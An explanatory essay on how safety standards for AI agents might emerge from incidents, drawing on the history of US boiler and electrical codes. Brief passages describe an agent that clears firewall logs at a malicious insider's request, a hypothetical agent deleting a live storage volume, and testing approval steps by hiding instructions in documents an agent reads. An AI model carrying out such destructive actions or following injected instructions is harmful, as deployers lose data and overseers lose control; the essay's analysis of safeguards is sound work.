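# How deployment safety standards for AI agents might grow out of practitioner incidents

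## What a deployment standard for AI agents is, and how practice becomes a rule

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools such as databases, web browsers or payment systems, with little human input at each step. For example, an agent with the right access can clear a full storage account itself, whereas a chatbot would only explain how. A deployment safety standard for agents is a written set of precautions for organisations that deploy them, such as limits on which systems an agent may reach and rules for which actions need a person's approval first.

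Standards of this kind are new and still limited. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards only in February 2026, partly to help industry write such standards, according to *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standard-setting in the United States. Agents were already in use by then, and some had deleted company data. Boilers, electrical equipment and many consumer products have a similar history. Repeated accidents led people to adopt precautions, and some of those precautions became written codes that insurers and the law relied on.

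### The agent and the people responsible for it

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes agents by their common features, chiefly some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a user's goal. An agent is built around a language model, which receives instructions and a goal, proposes a step and calls a tool to carry it out. The result comes back as new input, and the model proposes the next step. Builders can add controls around this loop, such as access limits or approval requirements, and keep a log of what the agent does.

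Several companies usually stand behind one agent. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, separate the developers of foundation models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from the downstream developers that build agent products on those models. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work in its own operations, as a bank or a hospital group might. One company can hold more than one of these roles. IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, even where an outside firm supplied the agent. (Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains one of the standards their study compares. They disclose the conflict of interest.)

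### Why the model is only part of the risk

IMDA defines an agent's action-space as the range of things its tools and permissions let it do. Its autonomy is how much it decides for itself how to reach the goal. Two deployers can therefore use the same model and face very different risks. One may let it read but not change files to diagnose faults, while the other lets it write code, run the tests and deploy the result without asking anybody.

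An agent gets its permissions through credentials, the keys or tokens that software uses to prove its identity to other software. The holder of a credential can do whatever it allows, even if the holder is a thief or an agent that has misread its task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, says that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" that agents can introduce. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. A more discerning model might have refused to clean up the logs, but an agent without permission to change them could not have done it, regardless of its judgment.

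Security engineers call the remedy least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task needs. IMDA adds that deployers should prefer access controls to instructions in the prompt, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction. But some tasks require the power to delete or to pay, so limiting access is not enough and a person has to supervise the agent. That person may approve every action, approve only the critical ones, or read the logs afterwards. The deployer makes most of these choices, so a safety test of the model alone would miss them.

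### Norms, standards, codes, certificates and laws

A practitioner norm is a precaution that people doing the work come to expect of one another before anyone makes it a formal rule. The main penalty for ignoring it is the disapproval of colleagues.

A consensus standard is a written technical rule that interested parties agree on within a private body. It stays voluntary until a contract or a law requires it. The procedure matters because competitors can use a shared rule to shut out a rival. A 2004 US statute, which Competition Policy International (2019) quotes, gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust liability and defines them by openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. When the testing firm NSS sued AMTSO, an organisation that sets standards for testing anti-malware software, the US Department of Justice argued in 2019 that whether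 AMTSO met this definition was a question of fact still to be resolved. Trout and colleagues describe a framework as a set of principles, often for internal use, and a standard as rigid enough for an outside auditor to check, though they concede that the line is blurry.

A model code is a set of rules that a private body drafts for governments to adopt as law. *Codes vs. Standards*, an article in the electrical trade magazine EC&M, distinguishes codes from standards by the fact that codes are written in language fit for adoption as law. The two often work together. Telgian, a fire-protection firm, gives the example of a building code that requires sprinklers in a certain type of building and refers to a separate standard, NFPA 13, for how to design and install them. A jurisdiction that adopts the code also makes the standard binding.

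Certification is a third party's statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. Electrical laboratories call the published result a listing. Certification gives a buyer no assurance about anything the standard doesn't require.

A law binds everyone within its scope, including those who had no part in drafting it. Legislators and regulators can write the technical detail themselves, or they can make a private standard binding by naming it in the law, which is called incorporation by reference. In Circular A-119, the White House budget office (OMB, 2020) directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-unique ones, unless doing so would conflict with law or be impractical. Incorporation can make legal requirements harder for the public to access, because copyright can protect the text of a private standard. A 2014 rule therefore requires an agency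 that incorporates a standard to summarise it and explain how the public can obtain it.

### How insurers decide what to cover

Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. The underwriter wants to know how likely an applicant is to suffer a loss, and a recognised certificate can replace part of that inquiry.

An exclusion is a clause in an insurance policy that removes a kind of loss from cover. It limits what the insurer might have to pay, but the deployer then bears the loss, and the insurer has less reason to find out how to prevent it.

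Moral hazard is the tendency of insured parties to take more risk once someone else will pay for the consequences. A company with generous cover for lost data might stop testing its backups. Insurers try to limit this with deductibles, which leave the first part of each loss with the policyholder, and with conditions on how the policyholder behaves. Such conditions can make a voluntary precaution nearly compulsory.

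### Seven stages from incident to law

A workplace precaution can enter the law in seven stages: incident, diagnosis, shared practice, written rule, test or inspection, condition set by an insurer or buyer, and reference in law. A hypothetical story below illustrates these stages with the rule that an agent must get a person's approval before an irreversible deletion. The company, committee, insurer and regulator in the story are invented, but the guidance and research cited by name are real.

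An incident, in the strict sense, is an event in which an agent's operation caused harm. Suppose a software company asked an agent to cut its cloud bill, and the agent deleted a storage volume that no running program seemed to use. The volume held the only copy of three weeks of customer orders, so the deletion was an incident. It would have been a near miss if a colleague had found another copy on a laptop.

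**Diagnosis.** The engineers read the logs and found that the model had mistaken a live volume for a leftover one. The credential it used, created for another job, allowed deletion anywhere in the account, and the workflow didn't require a person's approval. The company could respond with a better model, a narrower credential or an approval step. If it looked no further than the model's mistake, it would wait for the next version, and no rule about approval would result. Engineers may also lack the evidence to find the cause. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that fragmented logs and decisions spread across several agents can hide which component caused an error.

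The company publishes an account of the incident, and engineers elsewhere recognise their own set-up in it. Over some months, they come to expect one another to use an approval step. This **shared practice** is still loose. Some teams require approval for every deletion, others only for deletions of customer data, and teams tend to skip the step when a deadline is close.

Actual practice is similarly uneven. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on interviews with software practitioners and a survey of 115 people. Participants granted permissions by rules of thumb such as scope, risk and familiarity, without fully assessing what the agent was about to do, and their oversight varied with time pressure. Some firms are stricter than the approval rule would require. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, scores each type of IT request by how severe an error could be, whether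 anyone can undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest-risk 60 per cent of tickets alone, needs an engineer's approval for the next 30 per cent, and does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include production deployments and security changes.

**Written rule.** A committee of deployers, developers, insurers and customers now has to settle what the norm left open. Its text might read: "The deployer shall ensure that no agent can carry out a deletion that the deployer cannot reverse until an authorised person has approved it. The deployer, and not the agent, shall determine which deletions need approval." An instruction in the prompt would not satisfy this rule, because the agent could still carry out the deletion. The rule covers only deletions that the deployer cannot reverse, so a deployer whose system holds deleted files for thirty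 days before destroying them could legitimately let the agent delete freely, provided that the agent cannot empty the store.

Published advice already contains most of this rule. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval checkpoints for deleting critical records, and say designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary. IMDA lists "permanently deleting data" among the irreversible actions that should wait for human approval. Both documents are guidance, and neither makes the rule a requirement that auditors certify deployers against.

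An inspector could ask whether a system has an approval step, but she could also test whether the step works. She could build a copy of the system, fill it with dummy records and try to get the agent to delete them, for example by ordering it to directly or by hiding an instruction in a document it reads. Trout and colleagues compare the two methods to asking whether a car has brakes and measuring its stopping distance.

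The person who approves an agent's actions needs testing too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on decades of research on automation to argue that having an overseer does not ensure reliable oversight, and that current ways of building and deploying agents degrade it. Somebody who has approved two hundred harmless deletions may well approve the next one without reading it. This is probably the weakest point of the approval rule, because a deployer can comply fully and still have a reviewer who approves by habit. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, and an inspector could demand those figures.

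**Condition set by an insurer or buyer.** An insurer may cover lost data only if the deployer holds a current certificate, or may set a higher deductible for deployers without one. If the deployer switched off the approval step a month before the loss, the insurer may refuse the claim. Similarly, Trout and colleagues note that in cyber insurance, a lapsed or misrepresented certificate under the information-security standard ISO 27001 can lead to a dispute over coverage. A buyer, such as a hospital purchasing an agent-run records service, can also write the standard into the contract.

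**Reference in law.** A regulator may require health care deployers to follow the 2029 edition of the standard. If no regulator acts, a customer who lost data may still sue for negligence. The court must then decide the standard of care, the level of precaution it expects of a reasonable party, and the written rule becomes evidence of what careful deployers do. Trout and colleagues expect that under US common law, certification will almost never decide a case on its own, because courts weigh the burden of a further precaution against its benefit. That comparison is easy for a rare deletion of irreplaceable records, where a minute of someone's time could prevent a permanent loss. It is harder for an agent that makes thousands of small deletions a day.

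A regulation that cites a dated edition of a standard also stays tied to that edition until someone updates the reference. OMB suggested that agencies review incorporated standards every three to five years, which is slow for products that change within months.

### Stopping early and skipping ahead

A practice can stop at any of these stages. The company may keep its incident quiet, nobody may be willing to sit on a committee and draft a standard from a good norm, or insurers may ignore the standard that results. It is also not always better for a rule to become law. Trout and colleagues warn that legislatures can lock in a premature standard that has little to do with actual risk or that companies can easily game.

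Practices also skip stages. An insurer can insist on an approval step before any committee has drafted one, and a legislature can demand oversight before practitioners have worked out how to provide it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while those systems are in use, though practitioners are still working out how to do this for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the article presupposes a kind of control that is difficult to establish for agents, in which overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. When an action is irreversible, such as a permanent deletion, a person can only intervene beforehand.

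What conditions allowed some earlier precautions to become rules while others stalled? Does the deployment of AI agents, as of December 2026, meet those conditions?

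## Steam boilers: from explosions to a uniform code

Congress first debated a ban on high-pressure steamboat engines in 1824, and American engineers published a uniform boiler code in 1915. Between those dates, the steps from incident to law came out of order. A federal law required inspections before inspectors had criteria to apply, and an insurer set conditions on boilers decades before there was a national standard.

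A steam boiler is a closed vessel in which a fire heats water. The water is under pressure, so it gets hotter than its normal boiling point. If the shell tears, some of the water immediately turns to steam, which expands and blows the boiler apart.

### Steamboats and the first federal laws

In 1824 the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbor and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives discussed barring high-pressure engines, but it had almost no information about how engines and boilers worked, and the proposal did not pass, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Six years later the Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis, killing about 60, and the House told the Treasury Secretary to investigate. He paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Historians regard the payment as the first federal grant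 for scientific research, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994).

Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team tested boilers, blowing some up in a quarry outside the city. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into a boiler full of hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, although many people believed it caused explosions.

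The findings were slow to reach people working on the rivers. The Institute published its report in its own journal but printed only 500 separate copies, and members of Congress were still arguing about the causes of explosions a decade later. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from the Institute's.

In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and the House then passed a bill that the Senate had already approved. The 1838 act, the first federal safety regulation, required a boiler inspection every six months but set no criteria for it. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only income was the five dollars that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. The act also made an explosion itself evidence of negligence, which should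 have helped victims in court, but few sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

In 1852, a second act replaced this system for passenger boats. The government now paid the inspectors, who worked under nine supervising inspectors (Stein, 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). Every year they had to give each boiler a hydrostatic test, pumping in water at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. Because water hardly compresses, a weak boiler that fails the test leaks or splits without exploding. The act limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch (psi). It also required safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it, and barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamboat that did not comply.

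Langlois and colleagues divided explosions on the western rivers by the miles that passengers and crews travelled. This rate fell by two thirds between 1838 and 1852, from about 0.024 explosions per million person-miles to about 0.008. Counts of explosions alone are misleading for these years because traffic more than tripled, while the paper's figures work out at 14 explosions in 1838 and 16 in 1852. The rate then fell to about 0.002 in 1853 and stayed below 0.005 until the series ends in 1860.

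Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 act, but they did find that the 1852 act reduced explosions. If the earlier trend had continued, the explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 would have averaged about 2.7 times the actual rate. They argue that boats were already becoming safer before that act, because mechanics were gradually improving the machinery and ownership was becoming more concentrated, which gave owners more reason to supervise their crews. Their account challenges that of the historian John G. Burke, who had presented federal regulation as the answer to a failing unregulated system.

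That estimate rests on only eight years after the act, with between three and ten explosions in each. Around the time of the act, boats also began to adopt a separate pump that kept the boiler supplied with water while they were docked, which removed a common cause of explosions. Still, the effect disappeared when the three economists moved their assumed turning point back to 1848 or 1850, which supports the law as a cause. They also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. This is conjecture, because their model has no measure of research, and the 500 copies are evidence against it.

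### An insurer that sent inspectors

The steamboat acts did not cover boilers in factories. In 1857 young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed a discussion society called the Polytechnic Club, where they often debated why boilers exploded. According to HSB, the insurer that grew out of the club, many factory owners treated explosions as acts of God and expected to lose a worker or two. HSB opened as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in June 1866, a year after boilers on the steamboat Sultana exploded and killed more than 1,500 people.

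The company sold inspection and insurance together. A factory owner who wanted insurance had to let the company's inspector examine the boiler. The company had its own reason to inspect carefully, because it would have to pay if a boiler it had passed exploded, whereas the inspector of 1838 was paid five dollars whether or not the boiler held.

An insurer that inspects many boilers also learns which designs fail. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates HSB's "Hartford Standards" to 1888, twenty-two years after the company's founding. The American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them a year later as the Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications. This was slower than HSB's history suggests when it claims that the standards quickly became the specifications for building and maintaining boilers. The insurer and manufacturers now shared a written rule, but no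 law required anyone to follow it.

Explosions remained common. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the following decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so very roughly one in 500 exploded each year. Owners were also running boilers at higher pressures, with a typical pressure rising from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890.

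### The Grover explosion

On the morning of 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. About 400 people were at work, half of them in the part of the building that collapsed. The collapse broke the sprinkler pipes, and fire broke out within minutes. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117, according to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905). ASME's histories date it to 10 March, but The Locomotive's account and the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) both give 20 March. A cable dated New York, 21 March, printed in the New Zealand Gisborne Times' *Holocaust in America* (1905), fits the later date, though its early count of about 140 bodies was far too high.

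The Locomotive was the magazine of Hartford Steam Boiler, which had insured and inspected the boiler since its construction in 1891. The boiler had passed a hydrostatic test at 150 psi when new, and an inspector had declared it perfectly safe on 28 December 1904. The factory apparently did not use it again until the day before the explosion, when the larger boiler went out of service.

The Locomotive blamed the Grover explosion on a crack in the boiler's lap seam, where the boilermaker had overlapped the edges of a rolled plate and riveted them together. Such a crack starts between the overlapping edges, where nobody can see it, and may run deep along the joint before it breaks through and leaks. Investigators usually suspected low water and a careless engineer. But Massachusetts already required each boiler to have a fusible plug, a piece of soft metal that melts and releases steam if the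 water falls too low, and the plug from the Grover boiler had not melted.

The insurer had an obvious interest in showing that no inspector could have found the crack. But two state inspectors and three from insurance companies all testified at the inquest that no known test would reveal one. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and said that the moral responsibility lay with whoever had devised this type of boiler.

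Engineers already knew about lap-seam cracks before the Grover explosion. The trade journal American Machinist ran an article on them in December 1897, which Farm Collector has since reprinted. Engineers learned little new about the cause from the explosion, but it made the danger a public concern in one state and showed that inspection, even by a company with its own money at stake, could not make up for a bad design.

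### From Massachusetts to a national code

Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. The rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 psi and included requirements for plugs and rivets. Boilers in the state still exploded, including one at an ice plant near Pittsfield that killed 17 people in December 1910, according to newspaper reports collected in US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*.

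Other states and cities wrote their own rules, and each wanted its own stamp on the boiler, which created a problem for manufacturers who sold across state lines. C. E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, recalled seeing a boiler with twenty-two stamps.

ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a single set of specifications. Brennan lists an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer and two boiler manufacturers among its members. But some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure, and several railroad managers wanted a separate inspection regime for locomotives. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to the society in 1914 to protest "propaganda" for state control of boiler design and accused it of trying to sabotage his company.

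The first edition of the code is dated 1914, but ASME issued it in the spring of 1915. It ran to 114 pages, according to the library record for ASME's *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914). According to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*, the society set up a procedure in June 1915 for answering questions about what the code meant, and in October 1916 it created a committee made up only of representatives from states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to. The committee gave the officials who enforced the rules a formal channel to the people who wrote them.

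States brought the code into law in different ways:

- California printed all 114 pages behind its own short orders on matters such as inspection. The committee named in California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* included two insurers, a boiler works, the city of Los Angeles and two unions.
- Maine kept the power to write its own rules but tied them to the code. A bill of 1957, Maine Legislature's *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels* (1957), has the state's rules conform "as nearly as practicable" to ASME's, including its amendments and interpretations.
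- Massachusetts now lets its board write rules or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization", in the words of Massachusetts Legislature's *Duties of board of boiler rules*. For heating boilers, the board has adopted the 2019 edition of the relevant ASME section by name.

By 2024, 49 states and every Canadian province had made parts of the code law, according to ASME (2024).

States that shared a code could still enforce it separately. Ohio, for example, would want to examine a Pennsylvania boiler itself if it did not trust the Pennsylvania inspector. Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, and six other chief inspectors therefore founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in December 1919. The board set uniform qualifications for inspectors and issued commissions to those who met them. It also let manufacturers register each boiler and file a report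 on its construction. Myers summed up the aim as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By 1924 the board had commissioned 338 inspectors and authorised 75 manufacturers, and 20,000 boilers carried its mark.

### Why an inspector could check the rule

The code's full title promised rules for "allowable working pressures", and an inspector can work out such a pressure from a handful of measurements. Iowa still uses the calculation for boilers installed before July 1983, in Iowa Administrative Code's *Maximum allowable working pressure for steel boilers* (2012):

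$$P = \frac{TS \times t \times E}{R \times FS}$$

P is the highest pressure at which the owner may run the boiler. TS is the tensile strength of the steel, the pull per square inch at which it breaks. R is the inside radius of the shell, and t is the thickness of the plate. E is the efficiency of the joint, which the New York Department of Labor's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* define as the strength of a length of riveted joint divided by that of the same length of solid plate. FS is the factor of safety.

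The formula follows from the forces on a cylinder. Steam at pressure P pushes the two lengthwise halves of the shell apart with a force of P × 2R for each inch of length, because 2R is the width it acts across. The walls on either side hold the halves together with a force of at most TS × 2t per inch. A shell without seams therefore bursts when P reaches TS × t / R, so a wider boiler is weaker than a narrow one made of the same plate. The joint is weaker than the plate, so the formula multiplies by E, and dividing by FS keeps the working pressure well below the bursting point.

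Suppose a boiler has a radius of 30 inches and is made of half-inch steel plate with a tensile strength of 55,000 psi and a joint efficiency of 0.80. Its bursting pressure is 55,000 × 0.5 × 0.80 / 30, or about 733 psi. With a safety factor of 5, the owner may run it at up to about 147 psi, so a gauge reading of 170 psi would be a breach.

Two inspectors who measure the same boiler should get nearly the same answer, whatever they think of the owner. The strength of the steel is stamped on the plate. If it is unknown, Iowa's rule uses 55,000 psi, so inspectors can still do the calculation when records are missing. The safety factor is a matter of judgment, but the rule sets the same one for everybody. Before uniform rules, the factor varied between manufacturers and even between models, and Farm Collector describes the arguments that resulted.

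The calculation could not have revealed the crack in the Grover boiler, because it assumes that the seam is sound. With a safety factor of 5, a boiler at its permitted pressure should not burst until the seam has lost about four fifths of its strength, but a deep lap-joint crack can destroy nearly all of it. Rule-makers can still penalise a design that produces defects they cannot detect. Iowa, for example, sets a minimum factor of 4 but raises it to 8 for horizontal tubular boilers with continuous lap seams longer than 12 feet, which halves the pressure the owner may use.

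Such a rule may be based on a visible feature instead of the real cause. On the railway forum that reprinted The Locomotive's account, a steam enthusiast named Jim Templin argued in 2010 that the cracks came from punching rivet holes, which hardens the metal around them, and not from the lap seam itself. An inspector can see whether the plates overlap but cannot easily tell how a hole was made years ago. Templin offers little documentation, so his claim remains uncertain. If he is right, the rule condemned some sound boilers, though it was easy to enforce.

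### Did the code reduce explosions?

The ASME code probably reduced boiler explosions, but the evidence is much thinner than for the steamboat act of 1852. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code outstanding, yet its histories include no later count to compare with the 2,000 explosions of the 1880s. A fair comparison would also need the number of boilers in service each year, as the steamboat figures show.

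Several other changes also helped make boilers safer. According to Brennan's timeline, steel replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900, and butted plates, whose edges meet instead of overlapping, came into use during the same period. Babcock and Wilcox had also patented water-tube boilers by then. These heat the water inside narrow tubes, which, by the pressure formula, withstand far more pressure than a wide shell of the same thickness. X-ray examination of welded drums followed in the 1930s and could show flaws inside the metal that no inspector could have seen in 1905.

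Electric power also left fewer people working beside boilers, because a factory that bought its electricity from a central station no longer needed to raise steam for its machines. Explosions would have become rarer even if each remaining boiler had been as dangerous as before.

Even if these explanations are correct, the code may also have reduced explosions. Better steel protects people only if manufacturers use it and owners don't use up the extra strength by raising the pressure, as they had been doing before 1890. A formula with a fixed safety factor prevents that. Separating the effects would require comparing explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early with those in states that waited.

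### ASME v. Hydrolevel

Once states had made the code law, an official interpretation of it could ruin a company. In 1971 McDonnell and Miller dominated the market for low-water fuel cutoffs, which shut off a boiler's burner when the water runs low. A small firm called Hydrolevel had brought out a rival device. At oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, Hydrolevel's lawyer described a dinner at which James, a vice president of McDonnell and Miller, and Hardin, a vice president of Hartford Steam Boiler, planned a letter to the ASME boiler committee. The letter would look like a routine question about the code, and the answer would help McDonnell and Miller against Hydrolevel.

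Both men were volunteers on the subcommittee that handled such questions. Its chairman wrote the reply, and McDonnell and Miller's salesmen showed it to customers as proof that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. Hydrolevel eventually went bankrupt. It sued both companies and ASME.

ASME's leaders had not known of the scheme or approved it, and the society gained nothing from it. The U.S. Supreme Court still held the society liable in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The majority reasoned that the Court's precedent on "apparent authority" makes an organisation answerable for agents who seem to speak on its behalf, and that the subcommittee's letter carried the weight of ASME's reputation in boiler safety. The majority also thought that a standards body is best placed to prevent this kind of abuse. Three justices dissented. Damages and legal fees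 cost ASME more than $6 million.

After the ruling, a standards body could not defend itself by saying its volunteers had acted alone, so it had reason to check who was asking for an interpretation, who was drafting the answer and which companies employed them. It could not exclude everyone with a commercial interest, because manufacturers and insurers employed many of the engineers who understood boilers. The 2004 statute's definition of a standards body includes a balance of interests, which reflects the same difficulty.

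## Electrical wiring and appliances: insurers, a laboratory and a national code

American factories began installing electric light around 1880, before electricians had agreed on how to wire a building safely. According to *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021), the Associated Factory Mutual companies, a group of fire insurers, reported electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills they covered. Electricians made up rules as they worked, and some insurers wrote their own. By 1896 the country had five mutually incompatible wiring codes, so manufacturers could not easily design one product for the whole market. Boiler makers had a similar problem when they needed a stamp from every state.

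Changes to the rules also cost the power companies money. C. H. Wilmerding, president of their trade body, the National Electric Light Association, complained in 1896 that they often had to throw out large stocks of material that inspectors would no longer accept. His remarks are in the minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, which also describe an earlier attempt at a single code. In August 1890 the association and 14 insurance organisations met at Cape May and founded a joint bureau. Its committee drafted a code, and insurers' associations around the country generally accepted it. But the bureau's president never called a second meeting, and insurers went on amending the rules without the electrical companies. In 1893 insurance inspectors formed the Underwriters' National Electric Association and published their own wiring code, according to Mike Holt Enterprises'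 *NEC History and Purpose*.

### The Chicago fair and the first laboratory

The 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago had miles of new wiring inside buildings of plaster and jute. In 1892 its fire insurers considered refusing cover, and the Palace of Electricity worried them most, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' authorised company history. Two organisations of Chicago insurers asked their counterparts in Boston for help and brought in William Merrill, a young engineer who inspected wiring for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters.

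Merrill had already urged the Boston board to set up a system for testing electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the board had refused. The Chicago insurers had a more pressing need because they had to price a very large risk they could not judge themselves. Merrill inspected the wiring and exhibits, and his work was at least part of the reason the insurers wrote the policies.

UL Research Institutes' *Our History* reports no major electrical fire at the fair, while Earley writes that the jute front of the Palace of Electricity often caught fire. Both may be right if the fires were small. The worst fire of that summer, in the Cold Storage Building, killed twelve firemen. Investigators blamed a badly designed smokestack, not the wiring Merrill had come to inspect.

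After the fair, equipment makers asked Merrill how they could confirm that their products were safe. With $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' bodies, he opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire patrol station. On 24 March 1894 he tested an asbestos paper and reported that it was fireproof but not an insulator. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, began contributing money, and in 1895 the laboratory ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company now compares itself with UL.

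The asbestos test also shows how narrow a safety test can be. UL and other fire experts tested asbestos for fire resistance, which it had, and helped make it popular in houses and schools. It later proved deadly to people who inhaled it.

### How five codes became one

On 18 and 19 March 1896, 23 people met in New York at the hall of ASME, the society that later wrote the boiler code. They came from insurers, power companies, street railways, telegraph and telephone companies, the architects' institute, General Electric and Westinghouse. Merrill represented the National Board of Fire Underwriters. The organisers had printed the American and English rules in parallel columns, arranged by subject, and had a rough translation of the German rules.

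Delegates first argued about who should be represented. Alfred Stone, the architects' delegate, asked whether manufacturers belonged in a permanent organisation, and pointed out that Westinghouse had a seat while Western Electric did not. The chairman, William Hammer, replied that his committee had tried to make sure nobody could think the meeting was "packed".

They also disagreed about what kind of rules to write. W. J. Jenks wanted a short list of prohibitions, each beginning "Thou shalt not", instead of a textbook for wiremen. Another speaker warned that expensive requirements would stop people from building electrified shops, and then "there will be no money to pay insurance premiums". The speaker thought the Board of Trade's cautious rules had done this in London. Insurers therefore had a commercial reason to keep the rules affordable as well as a reason to make them strict.

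The committee that wrote the code tried to take the best requirements from the five American codes and added some from Germany and England. It sent a draft to about 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment. The resulting code, the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897, lists nine associations whose delegates had unanimously recommended it. By the 1899 edition of the *National Electric Code*, all nine had approved it.

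An inspector could check many of the rules by measuring. For example, the code set a maximum current for each size of copper wire, because a thin wire has more resistance than a thick one and the same current makes it hotter. A No. 6 wire could carry 65 amperes with a weatherproof covering but only 46 with a rubber one, because heat gradually spoils rubber. Other rules relied on the inspector's judgment. The code required an "approved case" for some motors and left the local inspection department to decide what qualified.

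### From insurers' rules to local law

The insurers had issued the code as their own rules, and most inspectors then worked in the insurance industry. Morris Mead of Pittsburgh's Bureau of Electricity told the 1896 conference that underwriters had the power to enforce rules in some places, but that others needed a city ordinance. He did not want rules that amounted to "Please, will you". William Brophy, an inspector from Boston, said that established firms complied willingly and that the trouble came from people who did cheap, bad work and hid it from both the insurance board and the city's wire inspector. An insurer can set conditions only for its own customers, so it could not have applied its rules to all of this work.

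In 1911 the Underwriters' National Electric Association dissolved, and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) took over the code. The NFPA is a private organisation whose members now include manufacturers, unions, insurers, firefighters and government officials. States and cities adopted its code into law, some with changes. In 1988 a lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court, at oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc*, that 26 states had adopted the code word for word and 19 with amendments.

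The NFPA revises the code every three years. According to IEEE's *National Electric Code*, many jurisdictions adopt the new edition within one or two cycles, while others stay on older editions. Local officials enforce the code through permits and inspections.

### Why the code needed a laboratory

The code covers installation, such as what size of wire to use, where to put a switchboard and how far to keep it from anything flammable. It does not show whether a particular company's switch will overheat, and a building inspector has no way to find out. The rules still called for "approved" fittings. Merrill pointed out at the 1896 conference that the word was in italics throughout the National Board's version.

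UL did the testing behind that word. Under a 1914 agreement, it worked with the NFPA and the National Board on installation rules, but it alone decided whether devices were suitable. A manufacturer applied for a test and sent in samples. In 1916 a test took a month on average, and about half the products passed. A council of outside experts, many of them prominent insurance men, had to approve the findings. UL then sent favourable results to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins.

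A good sample did not guarantee that the factory would keep making the product equally well, so in 1906 UL began a label service. Its inspectors visited factories and allowed the label only on goods that matched the tested sample. Merrill told the NFPA in 1914 that inspectors were working in about 1,000 factories and that manufacturers had used 40 million labels the year before. For some industries, UL also retested products after months or years of use. In the same speech, reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), Merrill argued that the labels also helped manufacturers because competition no longer forced them to lower their quality.

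At first, insurers and manufacturers shared the cost of the laboratory. *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011) reprints a 1912 address in which the National Board's president explained that the board paid for the buildings and charged no rent, while manufacturers paid for the work on their own products. In 1917 UL separated financially from the board and relied on manufacturers' fees. It charged the same whether a product passed or failed, so it gained nothing directly by passing a bad one. But it needed manufacturers to come back, which gave it some reason to be lenient. Insurers on its councils had reason to be strict, because they paid for fire damage. The pass rate of about half comes from UL's own authorised history, but if it is accurate, paying the fee did not guarantee a label.

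Some manufacturers objected to this power. A fire hose maker sued the National Board in 1911, alleging that the board was a monopoly in restraint of trade and had damaged the company's business.

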